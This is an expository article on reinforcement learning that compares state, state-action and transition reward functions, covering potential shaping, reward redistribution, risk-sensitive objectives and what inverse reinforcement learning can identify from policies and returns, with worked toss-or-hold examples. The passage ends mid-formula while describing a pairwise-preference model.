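# Reward functions on states, state-action pairs and transitions: what each can express and what behaviour reveals of it

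## Rewards, dynamics and what it means for two rewards to be equivalent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total numerical reward it receives over time. The reward function assigns these rewards to states, to pairs of a state and an action, or to whole transitions from one state, through an action, to the next. The choice among these three forms is mostly a formality for someone who only wants to train an agent in one known environment. It matters much more to someone inferring the reward from observed behaviour, because quite different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour, and how much they can differ depends on which form the reward may take.

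### The decision problem

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ (the dynamics), a reward function R, an initial state distribution μ₀ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent picks an action a in its current state s, and the environment draws the next state s', called the successor state, from the distribution τ(s,a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) assume in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the sets of states and actions are finite, which makes every reward function a finite table of numbers.

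A policy π gives, for each state, the probability with which the agent picks each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γ R(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ² R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

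Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, whatever π would have done, and follows π from then on. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + γ V^π(S') ], where S' is drawn from τ(s,a)

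V^π(s) = the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π picks in s

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Because the reward is averaged too, moving reward between successor states doesn't change the Q-function as long as the expected reward for each state-action pair stays the same. The difference Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of action a, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

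Averaging V^π over the initial state distribution gives a single score J(π), and J ranks all policies. For the best achievable behaviour there is a Q-function of its own, Q⋆, which satisfies the same kind of equation with a maximum in it:

Q⋆(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + γ max_b Q⋆(S',b) ]

An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q⋆ in each state. Q⋆ is unique, but there can be several optimal policies because actions can tie. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can achieve the maximum J and still choose suboptimal actions in states it never visits, so maximising J is not enough to make a policy optimal in this sense.

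### Three domains for a reward

A state-only reward r(s) depends only on the current state, so it fits the pleasure of being in a place. A warm room is pleasant while one sits in it, whatever one does there and wherever one goes next.

A state-action reward r(s,a) can represent the effort of an action, because that effort doesn't depend on the next state. For example, carrying a parcel up four flights of stairs is tiring whether or not anyone turns out to be home.

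A transition reward R(s,a,s') can describe the payoff of a gamble. In roulette, the same stake on red at the same table wins or loses depending on where the ball lands.

A state-only reward is a state-action reward that ignores the action, and a state-action reward is a transition reward that ignores the successor state. In any one MDP, the agent can replace a transition reward by its average over successor states and lose nothing, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, accordingly work with state-action rewards. But this average depends on the transition probabilities. For example, a casino can print the payouts of a roulette table without knowing whether the wheel is fair, but it needs the probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of a bet on red. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*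 (2023) grants that transition rewards add no generality to the task of finding a good policy, and notes that they can be easier to specify when the dynamics are unknown.

### When two rewards count as the same

Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on what one computes from them. Skalse and colleagues define equivalence relative to a function f, which can be any function that takes a reward function and returns something else, such as a policy, a Q-function or a ranking of trajectories. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent under f if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This divides all reward functions into groups, and a reward's group is called its invariance class under f.

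In this scheme, the learner does not know the true reward R and observes only f(R), for instance the policy of an expert who pursues R. A learner that fits its data perfectly arrives at some reward R' with f(R') = f(R), but the data give no reason to prefer R to any other reward in its class. More data of the same kind would not help, because f(R) already includes everything that unlimited data would reveal.

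Whether R and 2R are equivalent depends on f. If f maps a reward function to its set of optimal policies, R and 2R are in the same class, because doubling every reward doubles every Q-value and leaves the best actions unchanged. If f maps a reward function to the numerical return of every trajectory, R and 2R are in different classes unless all those returns are zero.

The same device also describes what a learned reward is for. Let g be the thing the user wants to compute from it, say an optimal policy. The user can put up with R' in place of R as long as g(R') = g(R). The classes of f therefore measure the ambiguity of a data source, while the classes of g measure the ambiguity that an application tolerates. The data are good enough for the application exactly when

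f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

or, put differently, when every class of f fits inside some class of g.

Suppose a neighbour takes the tram to work every morning, although she could walk or cycle. She may dislike walking and cycling, or she may love trams. Her commute alone does not show which is true, but that matters only if we want to understand her preferences rather than just predict where she will be at eight o'clock. Skalse and Abate make this distinction between imitation, where a wrong reward is harmless if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, and the study of what an agent actually wants. Cao and colleagues want to predict what agents will do after the environment changes, which also requires more than a reward that fits the observed behaviour.

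The definition implies that if f(R) alone determines g(R), then g cannot separate any two rewards that f does not separate. Further computation can therefore add ambiguity about the reward but never remove it. For example, if a policy is a function of a Q-function, two rewards with the same Q-function also give the same policy.

### Potential shaping

The best-known change of reward that leaves behaviour alone is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, the potential, and set

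R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The agent now gains extra reward when it enters a state with high potential and loses reward when it leaves. Suppose one state, home, has potential 10, every other state has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Entering home adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 when discounted to the moment of entry, so the round trip nets nothing. Staying longer does not help either, because each extra step at home changes the reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, which exactly cancels the gain from delaying the loss of 10.

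The general argument takes three lines:

1. Along any trajectory from s₀, the added terms are (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).
2. Hence the new Q-function is Q'^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − Φ(s), for every policy π.
3. Hence Q'^π(s,a) − Q'^π(s,b) = Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,b), for any two actions a and b.

In line 1 everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to zero as n grows because γ is below 1 and Φ takes finitely many values. Line 3 gives the result: every action in a state loses the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays put, and so do the gaps between them. The advantage function does not change at all. The ranking of whole policies survives too, as Skalse and colleagues show, because every J(π) drops by the same constant, the average of Φ over the initial states. (Where a process has terminal states, at which nothing further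 happens, the potential there must be zero.)

The cancellation happens along each trajectory, whatever its probability under τ, so potential shaping is safe under any dynamics. Redistributing reward over successor states, by contrast, preserves only an average under one particular τ.

Knowing the true reward approximately does not remove the problem either. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any neighbourhood of a reward function, however small, includes a line segment of shaped versions that rank all policies in the same order as the original. The segment comes from multiplying the shaping term of a non-constant potential by small enough numbers.

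### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), one tries to recover a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost function could be recovered from optimal control policies, and economists took up similar problems in the 1970s. The founding paper on IRL in machine learning is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward with which to build an agent that does well at some task.

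Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on the current state. The second assumption makes actions easier to compare, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show. With a state-only reward, Q^π(s,a) is r(s) plus γ times the expected V^π of the next state. Since r(s) is the same for every action, it drops out of the comparison, and the reward affects which action is better only through the values of the next states. The observed action is therefore optimal exactly when no other action leads to a higher expected V^π.

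Even so, many rewards pass the test. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics that select, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to choose a reward, but the chosen reward need not be the true one.

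Later work relaxed both assumptions. An IRL method needs a model of how the demonstrator's policy arises from its reward. Skalse and Abate list three such models that most of the literature uses.

In Ng and Russell's model, the demonstrator is optimal and takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. This data is rather uninformative, since the policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q⋆(s,a)), where a larger β means fewer errors. When choosing between two actions whose Q⋆ values differ by 1, a demonstrator with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) model the demonstrator this way, and their method returns a probability distribution over reward functions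 instead of a single best guess.

The soft-optimal demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness, namely α times the entropy of its choice at each step. Another name for its policy is the maximum causal entropy policy. It picks a with probability proportional to exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α), where the soft Q-function solves

Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S') + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(S',b)/α) ]

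The soft-optimal model replaces the maximum in the equation for Q⋆ with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. With α = 1 and two actions worth 5 each, the maximum is 5 and the soft version is 5 + log 2, about 5.69, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with one. This distinguishes the model from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose Q⋆ assumes optimal play from the next step on. Skalse and Abate defend the soft-optimal model with the example of a traveller who has limited ability to plan. She may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because she could miss one.

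Both noisy models are much more informative than the optimal one because they give every action positive probability. An observer with enough data can estimate the policy from action frequencies, and the log ratio of two actions' probabilities then gives the difference between their Q-values, multiplied by the known factor β or 1/α. The observer cannot recover the common level of the Q-values in a state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, for the soft-optimal case, that shifting the scores of all actions in a state equally leaves the policy unchanged. Potential shaping shifts both Q_soft and Q⋆ in this way, so none of the three demonstrators can reveal it.

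No human fits any of these models perfectly. For example, people discount the future in ways that a constant γ does not capture, and many are averse to risk. The models are still the natural setting for studying ambiguity, because a reward that stays ambiguous when the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator chooses is unlikely to become clear when the observer has to guess that too.

Researchers have analysed the three reward domains one at a time. Ng and Russell characterised the ambiguity for r(s), Cao and colleagues for r(s,a) with a soft-optimal demonstrator, and Skalse and colleagues for R(s,a,s') with all three demonstrators. According to Skalse and Abate, moving to transition rewards reveals structure that the earlier analyses could not capture.

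### The toss-or-hold example

A process with three states, A, B and C, is enough to show the differences numerically. In each state, the agent can either toss a coin, which takes it to A or C with equal probability, or hold, which takes it to B with certainty. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

| Action, in any of the three states | Next state A | Next state B | Next state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| toss | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
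| hold | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's next state depends only on its action, not on its current state. A transition reward for this process is a table of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers, nine of which are for transitions that can occur. A state-action reward has six numbers, and a state-only reward has three.

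## Converting a reward from one domain to another

Textbooks differ on which kind of reward belongs in the definition of an MDP, and mostly treat the choice as a matter of convenience. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, allow both r(s,a,s') and r(s,a), depending on the application. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* uses a reward on states and leaves the other two forms to an exercise. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, starts from the joint probability p(s',r|s,a) of the next state and the reward, which is more general than any of the three. The reward can then be random even when the whole transition is known, and both r(s,a) and r(s,a,s') are expectations computed from p.

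The example in that chapter is a robot that collects empty cans. If it searches with a low battery, it either finds some cans or runs out of power and has to be rescued, which gives a reward of −3. The reward depends on the next state, but averaging over the two outcomes gives a single expected reward for searching with a low battery.

This relaxed attitude makes sense for the textbooks' problem, which is to find a policy with a high expected return. Averages are good enough for that, and one can redesign the state space whenever it helps.

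### From transitions to state-action pairs

To turn a transition reward into a state-action reward, take each pair (s,a), multiply every R(s,a,s') by the probability of s', and add up:

r(s,a) = Σ_s' τ(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S')]

In the toss-or-hold example this reduces 18 numbers to six. The nine impossible transitions have weight zero and drop out.

Every policy has the same expected return under r as under R. To see this, fix a policy and write S_t and A_t for the state and action at step t.

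1. Given S_t and A_t, the next state has the distribution τ(S_t,A_t), whatever happened earlier.
2. So the expected value of R(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1}), given S_t and A_t, is r(S_t,A_t).
3. Averaging over S_t and A_t gives E[R(S_t,A_t,S_{t+1})] = E[r(S_t,A_t)].
4. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over t gives the same J(π) on both sides.

The proof also works when the first state is fixed, or when both the first state and action are fixed, so V^π and Q^π stay the same too. The reward appears in the equations for Q⋆ and Q_soft only through its expectation, so the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators behave exactly as before.

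The first step uses the transition probabilities of one particular process. Suppose the reward for a toss is +2 if it leads to A and −2 if it leads to C. With a fair coin, r(s,toss) = 0. With a coin that leads to A three times out of four, r(s,toss) = +1. The average reward changes even though the reward for each outcome does not, which becomes a serious problem when a learned reward has to work under new dynamics.

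### What averaging does to risk

Even with the right coin, averaging changes the distribution of returns. Under the averaged reward, toss and hold both earn 0 at every step, so every trajectory has a return of 0. Under the original reward, an agent that always tosses gets +2 or −2 at each step. Its return has mean 0 but is negative half the time, with a variance of 4/(1 − 0.81), about 21, and a standard deviation of about 4.6.

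None of this matters to an agent that maximises expected return, but it can matter to a risk-averse one. Suppose the agent maximises the mean return minus a tenth of the variance. Holding forever then scores 0 and tossing forever scores about −2.1, so the agent should hold. With the averaged reward, both score 0 and the agent is indifferent. Puterman and Chan accordingly give the averaging formula for criteria that depend on expected rewards.

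*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) compares the two kinds of reward in the example of a small shop, using "state-based" to mean r(s,a), not r(s). The shop has room for two items and starts empty. Placing an order costs 4 plus 2 per item, and each item sells for 8. In each of two periods, customers want zero, one or two items with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and any item left at the end is worth 1. An order for two items costs 8, so the first period ends with −8, 0 or +8, and the average is 0.

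Both rewards have the same optimal policy for expected profit, which is to order two items when the shop is empty and nothing otherwise. If the owner instead wants to maximise the probability of making at least 9, a Value-at-Risk objective, the best probability is 31.25% with the true reward and 18.75% with the averaged reward.

The averaged reward is also wrong about how to reach a total of 9. It makes selling nothing in the first period the only way to get there, because the loss of 8 has become 0 and two items are still on the shelf. In the real shop, an owner who sells nothing in the first period can't reach 9, because the loss of 8 still counts and selling both items brings in 16, for a total of 8.

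Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, revisited the shop example with an infinite horizon, a discount factor of 0.95 and a storage fee. They fixed a policy that always restocks to two items, approximated the distribution of its return with a normal curve and compared the result with simulations. The largest gap between the approximated and simulated cumulative distributions was about 0.145 with the averaged reward and 0.012 with a method that kept the original rewards.

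The averaged reward also made the return look less variable than it was. Ma and Yu explain that averaging removes the variation among rewards that follow the same state. This is right for the reward at a single step, but averaging can increase the variance of the whole return. One example is a reward that consists entirely of the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 and Φ(C) = −1. An agent that starts in B and always tosses has a return of exactly 0, because the terms cancel along every trajectory. After averaging, the reward for a toss is −Φ(s), nothing cancels, and the return has a standard deviation of about 2.1. The averaged reward therefore doesn't give a safe lower bound on risk.

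The method that kept the original rewards, state augmentation, turns each transition into a state. Each new state records the last transition and its reward, and the process continues from there as it would have from s'. The reward in the new state is the recorded reward. At the start there is no transition to record, so the process needs blank starting states with reward 0. Every reward now arrives one step late, and dividing all the rewards by γ corrects for the delay.

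Ma and Yu prove that every policy for the original process has a counterpart in the new one with the same distribution of returns. The new process has a larger state space, with up to |S|²·|A|·|J| + |S| states, where J is the set of possible reward values. The coin gamble goes from three states to 12, one for each of its nine possible transitions and three starting states. *Variance-Based Risk Estimations in Markov Processes via Transformation with State Lumping* (2019) applies the same transformation to mean-variance risk and exponential utility, and merges states to keep the number down. Many states in the coin gamble can be merged. For example, once the agent has reached A by a toss and won 2, it makes no difference whether it came from A, B or C.

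A risk-averse agent may also need to know how much it has earned so far. Somebody who needs 9 by tonight should choose differently if they already have 8 than if they have nothing. Ma and Yu therefore included the earnings so far in the state when they solved the two-period shop. Jiang, Mai and colleagues similarly add the accumulated cost to the state for agents that must keep their costs within a limit, and penalise only the trajectories that exceed the limit.

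### From state-action pairs to states, with extra states

The reward in the augmented process depends only on the state, so adding states can give us a state-only reward. If we start from r(s,a), there is a simpler way to do this, which is the subject of the exercise in Russell and Norvig.

1. For each pair (s,a), add a new state ⟨s,a⟩.
2. Let action a in state s lead to ⟨s,a⟩ with certainty.
3. In ⟨s,a⟩, offer a single action, which leads to the next original state with the probabilities τ(s,a).
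4. Give every original state reward 0 and every new state ⟨s,a⟩ reward r(s,a)/√γ.
5. Replace the discount factor γ by √γ.

One step has become two, which is why the discount factor changes. The agent is in ⟨s_t,a_t⟩ at step 2t + 1 of the new process, so the reward there contributes

(√γ)^(2t+1) · r(s_t,a_t)/√γ = γᵗ r(s_t,a_t)

to the return, exactly as in the original. With γ = 0.9, the new discount factor is about 0.949 and a reward of 1 becomes about 1.054. The toss-or-hold process grows from three states to nine.

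The returns match along every trajectory, so unlike averaging, this conversion preserves risk. It also preserves the choices of a soft-optimal agent. The new states offer only one action, so they add no entropy, and the entropy bonus in the original states keeps its weight because (√γ)^(2t) = γᵗ.

Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, applies the same construction to a transition reward, with one extra state for each triple (s,a,s'). He presents the result as a state-action reward and says that the same principle can convert it to a state-only reward. The second conversion is unnecessary because the reward already depends only on the state, since his original states have reward 0 for every action and his extra states have only one action.

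This conversion is of little use to a learner who observes only the original states. If a third action, "jump", also led to B with certainty, as hold does, but took more effort, a learner who saw the agent in A and then in B could not tell whether the agent had passed through ⟨A,hold⟩ or ⟨A,jump⟩, and so could not work out a reward for either. A learner who also sees the actions can build the extra states, but then has to estimate one number for each state-action pair, which is the same as estimating a state-action reward.

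### Why the original states are not enough

Suppose the new reward r̂ has to be a function of the original states. Then r̂(s) must equal r(s,a) for every state s and action a. With n states and m actions, this gives nm equations in n unknowns, which have a solution only if the action never affects the reward.

This demand is stricter than it needs to be, because potential shaping does no harm. So let us look for a state-only reward r̂ and a potential Φ with

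r̂(s) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')|s,a] − Φ(s), for every s and a

Now there are 2n unknowns, but one of them is wasted: adding a constant to Φ shifts the right-hand side by the same amount everywhere, and r̂ can absorb the shift. That leaves 2n − 1 useful unknowns for nm equations, which is already too few when there are two actions. (Extra states with a single action improve the count, since each adds two unknowns and only one equation.)

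In the toss-or-hold example, the mismatch is worse than six equations for five unknowns. Subtracting the equation for toss from the one for hold gives

r(s,hold) − r(s,toss) = γ[(Φ(A) + Φ(C))/2 − Φ(B)]

The right-hand side is the same for all s, so the conversion works only if the difference in reward between holding and tossing is the same in all three states. If holding in A has reward −1 and every other reward is 0, there is no solution.

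Even a state-only reward unrelated to r by shaping cannot rank all policies correctly, as two policies that start in B show. The first holds in A and tosses elsewhere, and the second holds in C and tosses elsewhere. A toss leads to A and C equally often, so at every step the two policies have the same probability of being in each state.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* expresses the expected return as a weighted sum of the rewards, in which the weight of a pair (s,a) is the discounted time the agent spends taking a in s. For a state-only reward, only the total discounted time in each state matters. Both policies have the same totals, so every state-only reward gives them equal scores. But with a reward of −1 for holding in A, the first policy scores about −3.1 and the second scores 0.

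### Reward on leaving and reward on arriving

A reward function on states does not specify whether the agent receives r(s) for the state it leaves or r(s') for the state it enters. This choice is separate from the time index, which also varies between authors. Sutton and Barto write R_{t+1} for the reward that follows action A_t, because it comes together with the next state, while others write R_t for the same reward.

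The arrival reward r(s') looks like a genuine transition reward, since it depends on where the agent ends up. But it is only a rescaled and shaped version of the leaving reward:

r(s') = r(s)/γ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = r(s)/γ

The shaping term equals r(s') − r(s)/γ, so the two copies of r(s)/γ cancel. Because shaping lowers every return by Φ(s₀), it follows that

return on arriving = (return on leaving − r(s₀))/γ

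From a fixed starting state, r(s₀) is the same for every policy, and dividing by γ does not change the order, so the two conventions rank all policies alike. For example, let γ = 0.9, r(A) = 2, r(B) = 1 and r(C) = −2, and start in A. Holding forever is worth 2 + 9 = 11 if the reward is received on leaving a state and 10 if it is received on arriving. Tossing forever is worth 2 on leaving and 0 on arriving. Holding is better by 9 on leaving and by 9/0.9 = 10 on arriving, because the second convention divides the difference by γ.

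The relation holds for each trajectory, not just on average, so it gives another way to write the coin gamble from earlier, in which a toss paid +2 on arrival in A and −2 on arrival in C. A leaving reward of 2/0.9 in A, 0 in B and −2/0.9 in C reproduces every return up to a constant. These three state rewards therefore preserve the spread of outcomes, which was lost in the six averages for state-action pairs. This is possible only because the original payouts depend on the arrival state s' alone.

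The two conventions can rank starting states differently, which matters when the agent chooses where to start. In the example with r(B) = 1, an agent that always holds gets 11 from A, 10 from B and 7 from C if the reward comes on leaving a state. If the reward comes on arriving, the agent gets 10 from each.

The factor 1/γ also matters to anyone who infers rewards from a noisy demonstrator. A gap of 1 between two Q⋆ values under the leaving convention becomes a gap of 1.11 under the arriving one. With β = 1, this raises the probability that the demonstrator chooses the better action from about 73% to about 75%. An observer who assumes the wrong convention will misjudge the size of the rewards by about 11%.

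Terminal states need more care. The grid world in Russell and Norvig, which Busa reproduces, has two terminal squares worth +1 and −1, and every other square is worth −0.04. If the agent received rewards only on leaving a state, it would never collect the +1, because it never leaves that square. The shaping argument also fails, because a potential must be zero at terminal states and r/γ is not. Both problems are solved by adding an empty state with reward 0, which the agent enters from either terminal square and never leaves. The agent then collects the +1 or −1 exactly once under either convention, and the two rankings agree again.

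## Moving reward between successor states, and which data reveal it

Changing both payouts of the coin gamble, +2 and −2, to 0 does not change how an agent that maximises expected return behaves. Someone who watches the agent to find out what it values therefore cannot tell whether it cares how the coin lands.

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution. A reward R' is a redistribution of R over successor states if

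E[R'(s,a,S')] = E[R(s,a,S')] for every s and a, where S' has the distribution τ(s,a)

In words, one can raise the reward for one successor state and lower it for another, as long as the probability-weighted average for each state-action pair stays the same. (The term "reward redistribution" also has an unrelated meaning, which is moving reward between time steps, for example from the end of a chess game to the move that decided it.)

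Impossible transitions have probability zero, so their rewards can be any number without changing the average reward. In the toss-or-hold example, holding never leads to A, so a reward of a million for holding and landing in A doesn't change any average.

The definition doubles as a test. To check whether two rewards are redistributions of each other, compute both averages for every pair (s,a) and compare them. One mismatch is enough to rule it out. Here is the pair of rewards that the rest of the example uses:

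| Transition, from any state | Probability | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| toss, reaching A | 1/2 | +2 | 0 |
| toss, reaching C | 1/2 | −2 | 0 |
| hold, reaching B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all three states, the average reward for a toss is 2/2 − 2/2 = 0 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and the average for holding is 1 under both, so R₁ and R₂ pass the test. If R₁ gave 3 instead of 2 for reaching A by a toss, its average for a toss would be 0.5 and they would fail. They would also fail with a biased coin, because the test uses the transition probabilities.

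### Why a Q-function hides the split

The best policy under both rewards is to hold forever, which is worth 10. Both rewards therefore give Q⋆(s,hold) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and Q⋆(s,toss) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in every state.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution, meaning that two rewards have the same Q-function if and only if they have the same averages.

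1. Two rewards with the same averages give the same Bellman equation, and that equation has a single solution. If two Q-functions both solved it and the largest gap between them were d, the right-hand sides would differ by at most γd. Then d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0.
2. In the other direction, rearrange the Bellman equation to get E[R(s,a,S')] = Q^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(S')]. Everything on the right comes from the Q-function, the policy and the dynamics, so an observer who knows these can compute the averages.

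The same proof covers Q⋆ and Q_soft, with V^π replaced by the maximum for Q⋆ and by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials for Q_soft. In the example, an observer who knows that Q⋆ is 10 for holding and 9 for tossing can infer that V⋆ is 10 in every state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state, which is 9, gives an average reward of 10 − 9 = 1 for holding and 9 − 9 = 0 for tossing. The observer can't determine how the 0 is split between A and C, because every split gives the same Q⋆.

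### Noisy policies hide the split and the shaping

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 holds with probability 73% in each state, since the two Q⋆ values differ by 1. A soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 does the same. Both again behave the same way under R₁ and R₂.

Potential shaping also leaves these policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that either demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. For the soft-optimal demonstrator, suppose that R and R' lead to the same policy.

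1. The log ratios of the action probabilities are the same, so the two soft Q-functions can differ only by an amount that depends on the state: Q'_soft(s,a) = Q_soft(s,a) + B(s).
2. The soft value of each state, which is α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α), also rises by B(s).
3. Putting both into the rearranged Bellman equation gives E[R'(s,a,S')] = E[R(s,a,S')] + B(s) − γE[B(S')].
4. With Φ = −B, the right-hand side is the average of R after potential shaping. So R' has the same averages as a shaped version of R, which makes it a redistribution of that version.

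For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the maximum of Q⋆ takes the place of the soft value and rises by B(s) as well.

Suppose R₂ is shaped with a potential of −10 in B and 0 in A and C. In A and C, the reward is then 1 − 9 = −8 for holding and 0 for tossing. In B, it is 1 − 9 + 10 = 2 for holding and 10 for tossing. The reward for tossing is therefore 8 higher than for holding in every state, yet the agent still holds 73% of the time. This is because B now has a value of 20 and the other two states have a value of 10, so holding gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 in future value, which outweighs the loss of 8.

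Comparing averages would not show that this reward and R₁ lead to the same behaviour. A test that allows for shaping also requires solving the process for both rewards and comparing the optimal advantage functions, Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s). Skalse and colleagues show that these functions determine the reward up to redistribution and shaping, as the noisy policies do. For R₁, R₂ and the strange reward above, the advantage is 0 for holding and −1 for tossing in every state.

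An optimal demonstrator gives away even less. Suppose it takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that an observer can tell which actions are optimal. A reward R' then fits the data if there is a function Ψ of the state with

E[R'(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a

and the two sides are equal exactly for the observed actions. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function for R'. The reward appears only inside an average here too, so redistribution stays hidden, and the sizes of the gaps between actions are now hidden as well. In the example, paying 100 for holding instead of 1 would give the same optimal policy.

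In practice an observer sees trajectories rather than policies. With unlimited data from a noisy demonstrator, the only extra information the observer loses is about rewards in states that the agent can never reach.

### How much of the reward is visible

With n states and m actions, a transition reward has n entries for each of the nm state-action pairs, one per successor state, or n²m in total. Redistribution can change a pair's entries in any way that preserves one weighted average of them, so it has n − 1 free dimensions per pair, or nm(n − 1) overall.

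Shaping adds n more, one for each value of the potential. No nonzero shaping term is also a redistribution. If a shaping term had average zero for every state-action pair, we would have Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')|s,a], so the largest absolute value of Φ would be at most γ times itself, and Φ would be zero. This leaves n²m − nm(n − 1) − n = n(m − 1). A policy has the same number of free probabilities, since the m probabilities in each state add up to 1.

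| | Formula | Toss-or-hold | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries of the reward | n²m | 18 | 40,000 |
| Hidden by redistribution | nm(n − 1) | 12 | 39,600 |
| Hidden by shaping | n | 3 | 100 |
| Visible in a noisy policy | n(m − 1) | 3 | 300 |

So a perfectly observed policy in a process with 100 states and 4 actions determines 300 numbers out of 40,000. Most of the hidden numbers are rewards for transitions that never happen, so the gap matters less than its size suggests. In the toss-or-hold example, nine of the 12 hidden dimensions are rewards for impossible transitions, and only three concern the split between A and C, one for each state in which the agent can toss. If every action in the larger process had two possible outcomes, 39,200 of the 39,600 dimensions of redistribution would concern impossible transitions and 400 would concern real splits. How much redistribution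 matters within one environment depends on how random that environment is. In a deterministic process, it affects only impossible transitions, so it can't change the return of any trajectory that occurs.

### Data that reveal the split

A demonstrator has to choose before the coin lands, so its choices depend only on the average reward over the two outcomes. To see how the reward is split between them, we need data that depend on which way the coin landed.

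The simplest data of this kind are returns. Suppose an observer sees complete trajectories and the total discounted reward of each, like the final score in a video game. If the agent tosses, reaches A and then holds forever, its return under R₁ is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the toss leads to C instead, the return is −2 + 9 = 7. Under R₂ both returns are 9, so observing these two returns is enough to tell R₁ from R₂.

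More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that the returns of all possible trajectories from the initial states determine the reward up to two changes. One is potential shaping with a potential of zero in every initial state, and the other is any change to the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach.

1. Pick a reachable state s and fix one route to it. All trajectories that begin with this route share the same early rewards, so whatever R and R' disagree about on the way, they must make up for it afterwards by the same amount on every continuation.
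2. The gap between the two returns of a continuation therefore depends only on s. Call it Φ(s), the return under R minus the return under R'.
3. Now compare a continuation from s with what is left of it after one step to s'. The difference gives R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).
4. In an initial state, the continuation is the whole trajectory, so Φ is zero there.

Only shaping remains, and a non-zero shaping term cannot average zero for every state-action pair. Returns therefore reveal every redistribution of reward among reachable transitions. If the agent can start in any of the example's three states, Φ must be zero everywhere, so the observer learns all nine rewards that can occur.

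A Q-function therefore reveals shaping, including some that returns do not, but only returns reveal redistribution. Using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, and in a known environment they determine the reward of every possible transition that the agent can reach.

People rarely put exact numbers on behaviour, but they can often say which of two examples they like better. In a popular method of reward learning, a human labeller watches pairs of short clips of an agent and picks the better clip in each pair. The standard model assumes that the labeller picks ζ₁ over ζ₂ with probability

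P(ζ₁ over ζ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂))))

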